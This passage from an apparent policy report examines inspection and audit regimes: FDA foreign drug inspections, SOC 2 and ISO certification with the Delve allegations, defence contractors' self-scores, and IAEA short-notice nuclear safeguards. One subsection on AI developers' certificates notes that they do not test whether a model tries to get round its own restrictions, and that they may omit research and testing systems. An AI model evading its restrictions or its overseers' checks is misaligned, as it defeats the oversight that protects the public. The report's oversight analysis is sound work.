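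This difference affected much of the drug supply. As of March 2021, 73% of the plants making active ingredients for the US market and 52% of those making finished drugs were overseas. In the 2019 fiscal year, the FDA made 977 inspections of foreign drug plants and 694 of domestic ones. Of the foreign inspections, 305 were in India and 167 in China.

For years the FDA did not collect the information it needed to judge the effect of announcing inspections. GAO found in December 2019 that the agency did not systematically track which foreign inspections were unannounced, and the FDA added a database field for this only in June 2020. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, examined 132 foreign inspections that the FDA had made from 2016 to 2019 to investigate specific problems, and found that inspectors had not always recorded whether they had announced the visit. In July 2022 the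 inspector general said that announcing foreign inspections compromised the programme (Eglovitch, 2022, *HHS OIG criticizes FDA's foreign inspection program in new report*). It also found that the FDA's manual no longer listed a poor inspection history as a reason to arrive unannounced (Pink Sheet, *HHS OIG*). Advance notice seems especially likely to hide problems at a plant with a poor record.

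### What the Indian initiative could and couldn't show

From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut its notice for drug inspections in India to one business day or less. FDA and State Department staff in the country handled visa letters and hotel bookings. The FDA then ended the initiative, telling GAO that it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria for a scheme limited to one country and that it needed to analyse the data it had collected.

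Because there was no protocol, any change in the rate of serious findings is hard to interpret. If inspectors found more problems in those months, advance notice may have kept earlier inspectors from seeing them, but the FDA may also have picked worse plants or sent better inspectors. The agency did keep one useful practice from the initiative, which was to stop involving plants in travel arrangements, such as hotel bookings, that would reveal when an inspector was coming.

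Congress later directed the FDA to spend $3.5 million of its 2021 budget on pilot programmes for unannounced and short-notice inspections in India and China. The FDA planned to compare the cost and public health effects of these inspections with those of announced ones. GAO recommended that the agency first set measurable objectives and decide how it would collect and analyse the data. The pandemic then delayed the pilots, and from July 2020 the FDA announced all its inspections in advance, including domestic ones, for safety reasons.

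The FDA planned to use staff from its offices in India and China for the pilot because they can reach a plant quickly. But if they make most of the surprise visits and colleagues from the United States make most of the announced ones, a difference in findings could come from the inspectors rather than the notice. Leaders of a House committee complained in June 2024 of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in the foreign programme, according to Pharma Manufacturing. If some of that variation comes from the inspectors, it could easily hide or exaggerate an effect of surprise. The FDA could avoid this by choosing at random which plants get notice and sending the same inspectors to both groups.

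The pilot would also have to be large. If inspectors made serious findings at 10% of announced visits and 15% of surprise visits, the FDA would need about 680 inspections of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. In 2019 it made only 472 inspections in India and China together. If the rate at surprise visits were 20%, about 200 visits of each kind would be enough, so a pilot lasting a year or two could detect a large effect but would probably miss a moderate one.

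### The 2025 expansion

As of January 2025, the FDA was still evaluating interim results of the pilot. In *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), dated 6 May in a repost, the agency said it intended to expand unannounced inspections to more foreign plants making food, essential medicines and other medical products. It argued mainly that foreign companies should face the same scrutiny as domestic ones, and its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old practice a "double standard".

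Makary also said, "That ends today", which Becker's Hospital Review, in *FDA ends advance notice for foreign drugmaker inspections*, took to mean that foreign plants would no longer get advance notice. The FDA said only that it intended to expand surprise visits. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the agency makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in more than 90 countries, and it could not easily make all of them without warning.

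Staffing is one limit on surprise inspections abroad. Inspectors based in the FDA's foreign offices can visit at short notice, but in 2020 GAO told Congress that they performed only 27% of the inspections in China and 10% of those in India. The FDA expects each of them to make 15 inspections a year. Its offices in the two countries had 15 posts for drug inspectors, five of them vacant in November 2021. At that rate, ten inspectors could make about 150 visits a year and a full staff could make 225, fewer than half of the visits the FDA made there in 2019.

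The agency also does fewer inspections in total. In the 2023 fiscal year it inspected drug plants 621 times abroad and 444 times at home, 36% fewer overall than in 2019, partly because of a shortage of inspectors, according to GAO. A Senate spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year included $10 million for unannounced foreign inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Chides FDA For Prioritizing Foreign Inspections Based On Pre-approval Concerns*. There seems to be no public evaluation yet of whether the expansion has led inspectors to find more problems.

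### What surprise costs abroad

An inspector based in the United States may need several months to get a visa and arrange travel. The visa application can alert the plant to the visit, especially if the plant has to supply the invitation. The European Commission's Recommendation addresses this through the contract between certifier and manufacturer, under which the manufacturer signs an invitation in advance and leaves the date of the visit blank for the certifier to fill in. A regulator has no contract with the plants it inspects, but it could require a similar standing invitation from any plant that wants to export.

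Translation is a harder problem. The FDA has generally relied on translators supplied by the plant, and it can't judge their competence or confirm that they translate everything. If inspectors arrive by surprise without their own translator, they may have to rely on whichever employee speaks English, who may be the manager responsible for the problem. The FDA therefore planned a second pilot, in China and Hong Kong, to compare State Department translators with the plants' translators and its own local staff. Without independent translators, inspectors on an unannounced visit may see the machinery better but understand less of what the staff tell them.

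Protecting inspectors also costs money. Under the Recommendation, the contract should cover security for auditors who arrive unannounced, and the manufacturer should help pay for it. Local authorities may need to know about a government inspector's visit, and each additional person who knows could leak it. The FDA has also given security concerns as one reason it has trouble filling its foreign posts.

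Finally, an unannounced inspector may find the plant idle. The FDA's foreign inspection specialists each make 16 to 18 inspections a year on six three-week trips, or about three per trip, so one idle plant can waste a third of a trip. Eight of the 12 specialists GAO interviewed said they had little flexibility to extend a visit because the next one followed immediately, so an inspector may not be able to wait for production to resume.

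Under the Recommendation, manufacturers should tell the certifier when they will not be making the certified devices. This avoids wasted visits, but it also lets a dishonest manufacturer keep auditors out by falsely reporting that production has stopped. Certifiers can discourage this by occasionally visiting during a reported stoppage or by comparing reported stoppages with later shipments. Even when a plant is idle, inspectors can check its purchase records, stored raw materials and finished goods. At PIP, these would have revealed more than the production rooms, which looked normal.

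## Security certificates: SOC 2, ISO 27001 and controls that exist on paper

A bank that stores data with a software firm can rarely inspect the firm's systems, so it asks for an auditor's report or a certificate. Two common ones are a SOC 2 report, written by an American accountant, and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Some AI developers also have a certificate for ISO 42001, a similar standard published in 2023 for managing AI.

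Auditors of software firms have an advantage over the inspectors who arrived at PIP to find the labels gone from the drums, because computer systems record much of what staff do. Even on an agreed date, these auditors can still find good evidence about the past year. They lose that advantage if they look only at what the firm chooses to hand over.

### What stands behind a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A firm describes its system, and its managers assert in writing that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on those claims, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The examination may cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, but need not cover all five.

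A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design and presence of controls on one date. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* notes that it can suit a firm that has just changed its systems, for example after a merger, but that the auditor doesn't assess whether the controls work over time. A Type 2 report covers how the controls work over a period, usually 12 months but possibly from six to 18. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that the auditor checks how the controls operated on a sample of days in that period.

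A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and their results. Customers should read that part, because an auditor can give a favourable opinion and still record that some tests failed. A Type 2 opinion covers the whole period under review, whereas the opinion on a listed company's financial controls refers to the last day of the fiscal year. A firm that repairs a control in December can't hide that it was broken from January to November, provided the auditor's sample includes those months.

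### How a firm earns an ISO certificate

Certifiers of management systems follow a common standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. Malaysia has adopted the standard word for word as Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017).

In stage 1, the auditors review the firm's documents, talk to its staff and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. They also check that the firm is planning and carrying out internal audits. The certifier ISOQAR also calls this stage the document review in *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*. Auditors must tell the firm about anything that could count as a failure in stage 2, and the certifier must consider how long the firm needs to fix it when setting the stage 2 date. Another certifier, Schellman, schedules stage 2 one to nine months later, according to its *ISO Certification Services Processes*.

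Stage 2 takes place at the firm's premises and may include remote access to its computer systems. The auditors evaluate whether the firm has put its management system into practice and whether the system is effective. They gather evidence by sampling, and the standard lists interviews, observation and review of documents and records as methods. It allows other methods, so an auditor may try to defeat a control, but none of the listed methods requires this.

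A certificate normally lasts three years. Certifiers must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in recertification years, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole system.

The certifier and the firm agree the audit dates in advance, and the firm learns the auditors' names early enough to object to them. A guide normally accompanies each auditor and may witness the audit for the firm, but the auditors must make sure that guides don't influence it. Certifiers may also visit at short notice or unannounced, but the standard mentions this only for investigating complaints, responding to changes and following up on suspended clients. They must tell clients in advance what conditions would lead to such a visit. A firm that attracts no complaints could therefore keep its certificate for many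 years without a surprise visit, whereas European makers of higher-risk medical devices must expect at least one every five years.

| Evidence | What the auditor examined | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design and presence of the listed controls on one date | The controls existed then and should work if staff follow them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Samples of the controls in operation, usually over a year | The controls generally worked in that period, apart from the failures listed |
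| ISO stage 1 | Documents and readiness | Very little, since the firm has no certificate yet |
| ISO stage 2 | Implementation, by sampling at the firm's premises | The firm had a working system for managing the risks within the certificate's scope |
| ISO surveillance | Parts of that system, every year | The firm has kept the system going, though auditors may not have rechecked a particular control |

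An ISO certificate gives the reader less detail than a SOC 2 report because it doesn't list the auditors' tests. The certifier sends its audit report to the firm, and customers usually see only the certificate. Even the full report must carry a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample.

### Following one control from policy to bypass

Suppose a software firm requires a second engineer to approve every code change before it reaches customers. Without this rule, a single engineer could insert a serious flaw, by mistake or on purpose. An auditor can check this control in at least five ways, some of which can reveal much more than others.

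The easiest way to check a control is to read the policy. This can expose a poor design, such as an exemption for urgent repairs made at night, when mistakes are most likely, but it can't show whether engineers follow the policy.

The firm might also send a screenshot of the setting that makes its code system reject unapproved changes. If the setting is off, the rule depends on engineers remembering it. But a screenshot shows the setting for only one part of the code at one moment, and an administrator can turn the setting on, take the picture and turn it off again. The auditor can instead name parts of the code and watch an employee open their settings, which takes only a few minutes more and is harder to stage.

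A firm might give its auditor 25 code changes with their approvals. The auditor may find that an engineer approved his own change, or that an approval came after the change had gone live. This exposes careless approvals, but the firm can leave out changes that nobody approved. If it does, the auditor won't find one even in a sample of 2,500.

The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing the sample from a complete log of everything installed on the live systems, because a change that skipped review won't appear in the list of reviews. Suppose engineers made 4,000 changes last year and 80, or 2%, had no approval. A random sample of 25 has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 80, and a sample of 60 has a 70% chance. If the records are in a usable form, the auditor can have a computer match all 4,000 changes to their approvals, which would find all 80.

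The sampling method also matters when failures come in bursts. If all 80 unapproved changes happened during two days of emergency repairs, an auditor who checks every change made on 25 randomly chosen days of the year has only a 13% chance of finding any of them. An auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen changes has a 40% chance.

All of this depends on the log being complete. The auditor can test that by picking some files on the live systems and checking that the log explains how each one got there. A file with no entry means that engineers can put files there without logging them.

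Even a perfect log shows only what people have already done. To find a way around the approval control that nobody has used yet, the auditor can, with the firm's permission, try to install a harmless change without approval. The auditor should try from an ordinary engineer's account, an administrator's account and one of the automated accounts that programs use, since the control may block the first and let the others through. In most samples, a careful review looks the same as a quick click on "approve", so the auditor can also submit a change with a planted mistake to find out whether reviewers read what they approve.

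With a week's warning, the firm could rewrite the policy, correct the setting and choose 25 good examples. If it knew how the auditor would try to bypass a control, it could also close that loophole just beforehand. But as with the log on the press, it could do little about last year's records. An auditor who arrived unannounced and accepted a folder of screenshots would therefore learn less than one who gave notice and queried the log.

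### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping customers obtain certificates without real testing. Delve sold software that collected evidence for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and privacy laws. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the company had raised $32 million in 2025 at a valuation of about $300 million, with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator. It promised certification in days, a process that normally takes months.

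*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) claims that the company Delve produced false evidence, drafted the auditors' conclusions and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without checking them. According to Blasting News's account of the allegations, the evidence included minutes of board meetings that never took place and results of tests that nobody had run, and customers could either accept this material or do most of the work by hand. Infinity Compliance reports a further claim that many of Delve's advertised links to customers' computer systems were manual uploads, such as screenshots.

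DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 reports were almost identical and shared the same typo.

Delve denies the accusations. It told critics that it is an automation platform, that independent licensed auditors issue the reports and opinions, and that it gives customers templates for documenting their processes, not ready-made evidence. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. DeepDelver replied that Delve had not answered several of the charges, including the charge that web pages listed controls customers had never put in place.

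The matching text is suspicious but not conclusive. Audit firms reuse standard wording, and many small software firms run on the same cloud services with similar controls, so honest reports could look very similar. Identical descriptions of each firm's management and identical test results would be much harder to explain. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence. If an auditor tested code approvals, the papers should show which changes the auditor chose, from what list and on what date, and the customer's systems should contain those changes.

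Comparing many reports can also reveal problems that a single report can't. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that readers should be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. Suppose one firm in ten has at least one reportable incident in a year. If incidents at different firms are independent, the chance that 100 firms all have none is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. A buyer with one clean report can't see this pattern, but a professional body that collected reports from every auditor could.

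Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve, according to WeMoral and Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral also reports a class action. WeMoral is a little-known site and Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so neither is as reliable as a court record or an established newspaper. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the firms that relied on the certificates may bear some of the liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

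ISO already has rules against some of this. The Philippine accreditation body's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (PAB, 2021), used to assess certifiers, includes a ban on certifiers selling consultancy on the systems they certify. A certifier must also act if a consultancy implies that certification would be faster or easier with that certifier. It's unclear whether a software platform counts as a consultancy. SOC 2 audits come under the accounting profession's rules.

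In both schemes the audited firm typically chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. Technicians there returned to a random fifth of the chimneys. In a similar back-check for SOC 2, a second accountant would visit randomly chosen audited firms and draw new samples from the same logs. The logs stay the same, so the two accountants' results should agree more closely than two readings from a chimney, which would make a large difference easier to interpret.

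### Scores that defence contractors gave themselves

US defence contractors have often had no auditor. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards agency. They must also write a system security plan describing how they meet the requirements.

Contractors score themselves and send the result to the Pentagon. A perfect score is 110. Contractors lose points for each requirement they haven't met, and more for important ones, so a score can be as low as −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct the score until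 June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

MORSECORP admitted these facts when it settled. It also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month in which it reported a score of 104. Some controls were therefore missing both from its systems and from its documents.

For almost a year after the consultant's warning, the company knew its real score but did not report it to the Pentagon. An outside assessment protects a customer only if the customer receives the result. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

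The government alleged that in December 2020 Georgia Tech and its research arm reported a campus-wide cybersecurity score of 98, although the campus had no single computer system to score. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the score was allegedly for a "fictitious" environment. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research ran no anti-virus tools until December 2021. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025).

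In a third settlement, Raytheon and the Nightwing companies, which now own part of its former business, paid $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had worked on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts using an internal system that had no security plan, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. The defendants denied this. Raytheon had told certain government contractors in May 2020 that it believed the system broke the rules, and then replaced it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend*.

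### Insiders as detectors

All three of these cases began with an insider's lawsuit rather than an audit. The insiders sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep part of the money recovered.

| Contractor | Settlement | Who sued | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Its head of security | $851,000 (18.5%) |
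| Georgia Tech | $875,000 | Two former members of its cybersecurity team | $201,250 (23%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | A former director of engineering at Raytheon | $1,512,000 (18%) |

The MORSECORP plaintiff's position comes from Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

These people had worked in security or engineering, so they could compare the paperwork with the systems every day. An outsider who read Georgia Tech's score of 98 would have had no reason to ask whether the system it covered existed, but a member of the cybersecurity team would know. Insiders also see the systems without giving the firm notice, so it can't tidy up first as it could before an announced audit.

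But insiders are unreliable as a routine check. They have to notice the problem, understand that it breaks a rule and be willing to risk their careers. Miners at Upper Big Branch knew about the dangers underground, but none reported them to the anonymous hotline. The False Claims Act offers whistleblowers money as well as a way to complain, which probably helps. Three settlements can't show by how much, because nobody hears about the contractors whose staff kept quiet.

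Whistleblower lawsuits also tend to come years after the failings begin. The alleged failings at Raytheon began in 2015 and the lawsuit followed in 2021, while those at MORSECORP began in 2018 and the lawsuit followed in 2023. During those years, an attacker could have exploited the weaknesses that the contractors were supposed to have fixed.

The False Claims Act applies only when the false claim is for government money. A bank that relied on a worthless SOC 2 report could sue for its own losses, but an employee of the software firm couldn't use the Act to sue on the bank's behalf. That may be one reason the accusations against Delve came from an anonymous blog.

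### The Pentagon's turn to outside assessment, and back

The Pentagon planned to stop relying on contractors' own scores when it introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. Outside assessors would check contractors before they could win certain contracts. After a review in 2021, the department cut the number of levels from five to three and let more contractors assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

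Self-assessments under the revised scheme began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments for many holders of sensitive information were due a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected 35% of the defence industry to need an outside assessment every three years, and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level.

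On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments and began a 60-day review. On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove the requirement from contracts and open tenders (MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). The 110 security requirements still apply, and the department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and some government assessments (The National Law Review, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, 2026).

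Its main reason was cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for small firms that need an outside assessment and about $388,600 for those that may assess themselves. If the two groups are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for roughly a third of the higher figure, and most of the cost comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which contractors must still do.

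The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance is a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". She is right that a firm can pass an assessment and let its controls lapse the next day, and three years is a long gap between checks. But a self-assessment is also a check at one point in time, and the person doing it could lose a contract over the result. MORSECORP's two scores differed by 246 points, which is a single extreme case but shows how far a contractor's own score can be from an outsider's.

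The department could do part of the job at lower cost by using the remaining government assessments as back-checks. It would pick contractors at random, score them again and publish how far their self-assessed scores were off. The department could then estimate how much contractors overstate their security, and each contractor would face some risk of exposure.

### What AI developers' certificates leave out

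AI developers sell to the same cautious business customers as other software firms, so they obtain the same documents. Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and OpenAI tells business customers that it has a SOC 2 Type 2 report. These documents help a company decide whether to trust a developer with its data, but they provide much less evidence about whether the developer's most capable models are safe or whether its safeguards against misuse work.

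A SOC 2 report can miss controls that exist only on paper, partly because it covers only the system that management describes in it. For an AI developer, that system may be the service that handles customers' data, and the description may leave out the computers on which researchers train and test new models. If it does, the auditor's tests of code approval for the customer service don't show whether a researcher needs a second person's approval to give an experimental model access to the internet.

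The certificates are also limited in subject matter. None of the five SOC 2 categories covers whether a model will help someone build a weapon or try to get round its own restrictions. ISO 42001 comes closer because it covers how an organisation manages AI and its risks. But a certifier examines the management system. A developer could follow a sound procedure for assessing a new model's risks every time and still reach a conclusion that outside experts would reject.

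Timing matters more for AI developers than for most firms because they change their products so often. A Type 2 report on the 2025 calendar year doesn't cover a tool released in March 2026. The Mondaq commentary advises readers to ask what has changed since the auditor's tests, who carried out the tests and which systems the report leaves out. For an AI developer, readers can usually answer the last question by checking whether the system description includes its research computers and the environments where it tests its models.

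## Nuclear safeguards: short-notice inspections of secret facilities

Nuclear inspectors, like SOC 2 auditors, long saw mostly what the audited party had described to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its hardest work is at plants that enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges called cascades. Most power reactors need no more than 5%, but the same machines can enrich uranium to the much higher levels that bombs require.

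The design of a centrifuge is a commercial secret, and it could also help another country build a bomb. An honest operator and one that is cheating would therefore both prefer to keep inspectors out of the hall where the machines run.

### Declarations and accounts

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Most of these agreements follow a common model, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints. The state sends the IAEA the design of each plant and divides its facilities into areas where staff can measure all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. It reports changes in each area's material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur.

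Suppose a store starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 400. Its books should show 1,100. If staff weigh everything and find 1,097, the other three kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements. They can also compare one plant's reported shipments with the next plant's reported receipts, much as an auditor could have compared PIP's records with its supplier's.

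Three missing kilograms may only be a measurement error, and such errors grow with the size of the plant. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, assumed a typical error of 0.2% of the uranium-235 passing through. That comes to 13 kilograms a year at a small plant and 236 at one 18 times as large. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb after enriching it further. At the large plant, an operator could remove three times that amount in a year and the loss would still be within the typical error.

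### Seals, cameras and swabs

Inspectors also put seals on stores and equipment and install cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

In environmental sampling, inspectors swab surfaces or collect air, water, soil or plants, and laboratories test the samples for traces of nuclear material. A particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation if the facility claims to make only reactor fuel. Removing every particle from a building is much harder than altering its records.

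### A week, a day or two hours

The notice the IAEA must give depends on the place and on which agreements the state has accepted. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved as a model in 1997, requires states to declare more and lets inspectors go to more places. According to the IAEA, its main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025.

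| Type of access | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of most plants | One week |
| Routine inspection of plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| A randomly chosen portion of routine inspections | None |
| Extra access under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours |
| Extra access under the Protocol to any place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

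The two-hour rule is useful because inspectors who arrive for a routine check of one building can ask to see another. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the same two periods.

Even for unannounced inspections, the IAEA must, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which it expects to make them. Unless the state agrees otherwise, inspectors may use the Protocol's extra access only during regular working hours, so they would miss work done at night and cleared away before morning. The IAEA must request this access in writing and give its reasons. If the request concerns a discrepancy, the state normally gets a chance to explain it first, but the IAEA can skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

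US law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the government to notify a site's owner or operator in writing as soon as possible after the IAEA requests access under the Protocol. By contrast, it is illegal for a mine guard to give warning of a safety inspector's visit.

Under the Protocol, a visa application need not reveal a particular visit, which solves one problem the FDA faces abroad. States must give inspectors any multiple-entry visas they need within a month of a request, and the visas must be valid for at least a year.

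### Looking at centrifuges without learning their design

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology started the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to agree on how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the problem as making inspections credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators.

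In early 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls of centrifuge enrichment plants. Inspectors may ask to enter the halls during a scheduled visit or after arriving without warning, and the operator must admit them within two hours. Enrichment capacity is usually measured in separative work. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the project expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*).

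A two-hour delay gives an operator time to protect secrets by putting away drawings and covering a half-assembled machine. It is probably too short to hide the violation that worries inspectors, using a hall to make weapons-grade uranium, because restoring the pipework should take much longer and traces would remain.

Inspectors can also limit what they learn by making a narrower measurement. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* concerns a go/no-go check on enrichment inside the halls. With such a check, inspectors can find out whether the gas exceeds the permitted level without learning how well the centrifuges perform.

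The Additional Protocol applies the same idea more widely through "managed access". A state may ask for restrictions to protect commercial secrets, maintain safety or withhold information useful to bomb-makers, but the IAEA must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. An operator might drape a sheet over a machine, turn off the computer screens and choose the route through the building, while inspectors swab the floor and take radiation readings next to the sheet. If the sheet prevents them from answering their question, the state has to offer another way to answer it. The proposed "treaty-grade" audits of AI developers would need a similar compromise.

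At a location that the state has not declared, the Protocol lets inspectors take only environmental samples at first. They may look around and use their instruments only if the results do not resolve the question. A state can therefore let them test a military site without showing them around. If it can't admit them, it must make every reasonable effort to let them sample nearby or satisfy them by other means.

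### How often a violation escapes

Suppose inspectors visit at random, on average λ times a year, and every day carries the same chance of a visit whatever happened the day before. The chance that no inspector comes on a given day is 1 − λ/365. A violation lasting T years covers 365T days, so the chance that it meets no visit is

(1 − λ/365)^(365T) ≈ e^(−λT).

| Random visits a year | One-week violation escapes | One-month violation escapes | Three-month violation escapes |
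|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 72% | 37% |
| 12 | 79% | 37% | 5% |
| 24 | 63% | 14% | 0.2% |

If inspectors visit on a known monthly schedule, an operator can begin a three-week violation after one visit, finish it before the next, and escape detection every time. Increasing the schedule to 24 visits a year only forces the operator to finish within two weeks.

Fixed dates work better than random ones against a violation that the operator can't interrupt. A monthly visit is certain to fall during a violation lasting five weeks, but 12 random visits a year would all miss it about 32% of the time. The IAEA uses a mixture of scheduled and random visits, which covers violations that the operator can interrupt as well as those it can't.

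The formula also holds only if the operator can't guess when visits are unlikely. The model agreement limits how much routine inspection each plant may receive, and the limit for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. If inspectors had used the allowance by October, the operator could expect no more routine visits until January, so the IAEA needs to keep some visits in reserve.

A higher λ also does not help with a violation that staff can hide during the two hours before inspectors enter. Lingering evidence does help, because it makes T longer. Suppose a one-month violation leaves traces that a swab can still pick up six months later. If every visit includes swabs in the right places, T becomes seven months, and four random visits a year would miss the violation about 10% of the time instead of 72%. But the warning might arrive months late. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy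 of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, and that it uses such target times to decide how often to inspect.

### Making the operator commit first

Under the 1983 approach, an operator could feed undeclared uranium into a plant and take out undeclared product, and the accounts would still balance because neither was recorded. Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, proposed closing this gap by combining random visits with a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator would record the status of the plant's uranium cylinders every day. On arrival, inspectors would compare that day's entries with the actual cylinders.

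An hour or two of warning is much less useful to an operator who has already committed to an account of the day's activities. The operator might still disconnect an undeclared cylinder while the inspectors are on their way, so the researchers proposed cameras that would switch on when the inspection began.

They worked through a plant that had understated a capacity of 1,000 tonnes by 20%. Making a significant quantity of undeclared low-enriched uranium would take it 19 days. The operator would avoid the 14-day annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days, and r random visits would detect the operation with probability

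1 − (1 − 19/351)^r.

This is almost the same as 1 − e^(−λT), and it takes 13 visits to reach the IAEA's target of 50%. At that rate, a state that carried out the operation three times would have about a one in eight chance of escaping detection.

A more cautious operator who diverted only 10% of the capacity would be easier to catch, because the work would take about 37 days and seven visits a year would give a 50% chance of detection. Cheating at a bigger plant is much harder to catch. With 9,000 tonnes of capacity and 20% of it diverted, the work would take about two days. Thirteen visits a year would have only a 7% chance of catching it, and reaching 50% would take 122 visits, about one every three days.

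Boyer and colleagues at Los Alamos, another US laboratory, found a similar limit for highly enriched uranium. They concluded that unannounced inspections work only if making a significant quantity takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants. For large plants, they favoured unattended instruments that weigh every cylinder and measure enrichment continuously. Inspectors would still make four to seven unannounced visits a year, partly to look for tampering.

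An operator worried that continuous data could reveal how well its plant performs might agree to send the IAEA only a daily green, yellow, orange or red status signal. Inspectors would then find it harder to confirm that the instruments had worked properly. If one failure lost a week's data at the largest plant in the study, 96 cylinders would pass through unverified.

### North Korea: detection and refusal

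In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials, only once and in a small amount. Samples that inspectors took at its laboratory in Yongbyon contradicted this, indicating several rounds of separation. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores, which gave inspectors an idea of where to look next.

This was a success for detection, but the IAEA could not inspect the two sites. In 1993 it requested a special inspection, which under the model agreement requires the state's consent. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

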